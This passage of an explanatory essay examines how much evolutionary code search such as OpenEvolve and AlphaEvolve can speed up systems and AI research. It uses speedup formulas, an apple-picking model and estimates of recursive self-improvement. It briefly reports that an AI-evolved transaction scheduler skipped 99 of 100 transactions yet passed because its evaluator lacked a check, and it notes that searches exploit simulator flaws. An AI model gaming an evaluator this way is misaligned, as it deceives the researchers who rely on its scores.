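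Another task was to spread the parts of a large AI model over many processors so that none is overloaded. DeepSeek's public program took 540 milliseconds to do this, and an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. It sorts the parts by how busy they are and assigns them to processors in a zigzag. With four processors, the first four parts go to processors 1 to 4, and the next four go to processors 4 to 1. The company's program used the same idea, but that program is unlikely to have been in the training data of the language model OpenEvolve used.

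The size of this gain is uncertain. The times imply a speedup of 5.3, but the paper gives 5.0 in its text and 2 in its results table, and the group's later SIGOPS article gives 13.

That article also reports a more careful test of three search systems with two models, using three runs of 100 iterations for each combination. On the task with discounted machines in one region, OpenEvolve's policies with one model cost on average 6% more than the published policy, and those with the other cost 11% more. GEPA, another of the systems, beat the published policy with both models, by 3% and 6%. The original success came from a run of 400 iterations that found its best policy at iteration 389, so a run of 100 would have missed it. On the task of sending data between clouds, even the best average cost was 10% higher than that of the published solution.

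Cheng and colleagues regard their original results as a lower bound, because different students obtained them without much tuning. The later averages suggest that some of them were also lucky.

### Why simulators suit this field

Systems researchers often test an idea in a simulator before they build it. A simulator can run orders of magnitude faster than the real system, whose code is often too long to fit in a prompt. The simulator for the load-balancing task had only 168 lines. The part of the code that needs improving is usually short as well, so people can read the result. Cheng and colleagues understood every program their searches produced.

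They also argue that correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a scheduler has scheduled every task. The check is easy, but whoever writes the evaluator has to remember to include it. The transaction scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions succeeded because its evaluator lacked this check.

Cheng and colleagues do not expect search to work well on several kinds of systems problem:

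- **Changes to many parts at once.** In a protocol that keeps many computers in agreement, the rules for storing data, sending messages and detecting failures all depend on each other.
- **Unreliable evaluation.** No program can decide in general whether two database query plans always give the same answer.
- **Expensive evaluation.** A search could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars if each test costs hundreds.
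- **Problems that standard solvers handle.** Ordinary optimization software is often the better tool when someone can write the problem as a set of equations.

### What a faster stage does for the whole project

Suppose a project takes one year, and search can do a fraction f of the work s times as fast. That part now takes f/s years, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

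1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − f).

| Fraction of the work (f) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.42 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

When f is 0.3, making search another ten times faster has almost no benefit. Extending it to more of the work would be far more useful.

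The value 0.42 comes from a survey of 31 PhD students in systems research, who spent 21.5% of their time on algorithm design and 20.1% on evaluation, the two stages that search automates. If search makes these stages ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast. Google's claims of days instead of weeks, or two days instead of months, suggest that ten is a reasonable guess for the speedup s on suitable problems.

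But 0.42 is probably too high for the whole field. Cheng and colleagues estimate that just over a third of papers at the leading conferences have a performance-improving algorithm as their core contribution. If search helps only with these papers, and all papers take equally long, f is about 0.14 and the upper limit is 1.2. Some of these papers would also involve problems unsuitable for search.

The other stages of research may also take longer with search. Evaluators may need more work because a search can exploit flaws in a simulator that would not matter to a researcher testing a few ideas. According to the SIGOPS article, search makes it neither harder nor easier to choose problems, build an evaluator or write the paper, which seems optimistic about evaluators. Preparing the prompts and evaluators took a few hours to a few days per task, and the times in the table leave this out. That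 is little compared with months of work on an algorithm, but it could offset much of the gain on a small problem.

### How much of AI research search can reach

Nobody has published a value of f for AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the figures AI companies would have to release for outsiders to judge how much AI speeds up its own development. These include the share of research spending that goes to staff, experiments and running models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found almost no data on spending on running models in research.

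Reported speedups allow a rough guess at f, since by the formula an overall speedup of S requires f to be at least 1 − 1/S. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which implies that it helped with at least 29% to 50% of their work. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four, which implies at least 75%. These are self-reports, however, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the factor of four very likely too high. The estimates also cover every kind of help from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff going from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Much of that help needs no automatic score, so the fraction that evolutionary search could take over is probably much smaller.

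Staff time is also only part of the cost of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Better search barely shortens a project that spends most of its time waiting for a model to train, and may lengthen it if the search needs many more training runs.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, is much more optimistic. It claims that the leading American AI companies have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. It predicts that within a year or two their effective workforces will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. In the formula, adding workers of the same kind increases s. Adding workers increases f only if the new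 ones can do work that the earlier ones could not, such as deciding what to study or recognizing that an experiment was too small to prove anything.

### Changing the work to suit the search

Researchers can sometimes change the fraction f by reformulating a problem so that scoring a solution takes little compute. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this in March. He had an agent modify a program that trains a small language model for about five minutes on one processor, with the model's prediction error as the score. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. These cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%.

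Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the program by hand. But he wrote that the result was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", and that agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The successful changes included new settings for the training algorithm and a different random seed. The improvement from the new seed is more likely to be luck than progress.

Cunningham and Shetty expect such gains to run out quickly. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is fast but can reach only the lower branches. A fraction λ of the apples are within its reach, and people can reach all of them. If people find apples at rate r_H per dollar and the robot at rate r_A, and they spend x_H and x_A dollars, the fraction of apples left is

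λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and picks ten times as fast as people for the same money. It is the better investment at first. Once it has picked 44% of all the apples, few low ones remain, and spending another dollar on people gets just as many picked. People alone would have needed 2.7 times as much money to pick that 44%. But without people, the robot can never pick more than half. A second robot of the same kind hardly helps, whereas a better robot may reach higher branches.

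Cunningham and Shetty count AlphaEvolve's faster kernel and its scheduling rule among the cases where AI has found improvements that experts had missed. They give only loose estimates of how much agents could do in spring 2026, equivalent to about one week of professional work on well-studied algorithms in one passage and about a month in another.

The NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with their account. Two of the AI contributions they describe made training about 1.2% and 0.9% faster, using standard techniques such as replacing slow loops. Muon, a training algorithm that people invented while working on the speedrun, cut training time by 21%, and several companies have since used it in large models. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements together made training 33 times as fast, or about 4.4% each on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since its contributions came late, when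 large gains were harder to find.

The apple model leaves out two ways search could become more useful. A human discovery may create new opportunities for agents, as when a new training algorithm has settings to tune, and people can make branches easier to reach by building better evaluators. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick, and worse at the main stage of training, where it is expensive to learn whether a change works at full scale. A small test that reliably predicted the results of large training runs would therefore increase f more than most improvements to the search itself.

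### Whether the gains could feed on themselves

Even a modest speedup might become large if it led to better AI systems, which then sped up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, meaning the developer could train an equally good model with that much less computing. In the past, efficiency has grown about as fast as the resources spent on research. So the loop sustains itself only if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

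Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be growing. A gain of 15% per point would have made research about nine times as productive over the same 16 points. By the speed-up formula, that would require AI to help with nearly 90% of the work.

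The threshold depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. If we use the tenfold estimate and keep their other assumptions, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Other errors may have the opposite effect. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and research resources may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

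AlphaEvolve's known contribution to this loop is small. If efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress reduces the computing needed for training by 1% about every three days, so the 1% reduction from the faster Gemini kernel equals about three days of progress. Google may have made many other such gains, but it has not published a total.

A loop driven by easily scored work could also stop after what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process by 90% makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and eliminating it entirely only doubles the efficiency. Some processes also have a natural limit. A kernel that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will speed up the design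 of new architectures less than work such as making models run faster, because the results of such work take fewer resources to check.

This supports the view that models must first learn to keep a plan and build on experience. On that view, search will keep improving the parts of AI development that have a score, but progress will increasingly depend on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that research agents will improve benchmark scores but remain worse at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments.

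They also describe the opposite possibility, in which a system that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from little data and update themselves while in use. Search would then have supplied the missing ability. This is possible in principle, because a program can measure how well a model learns a new task. But a useful test of learning over weeks would itself take weeks, unless someone found a short test that predicts the result.
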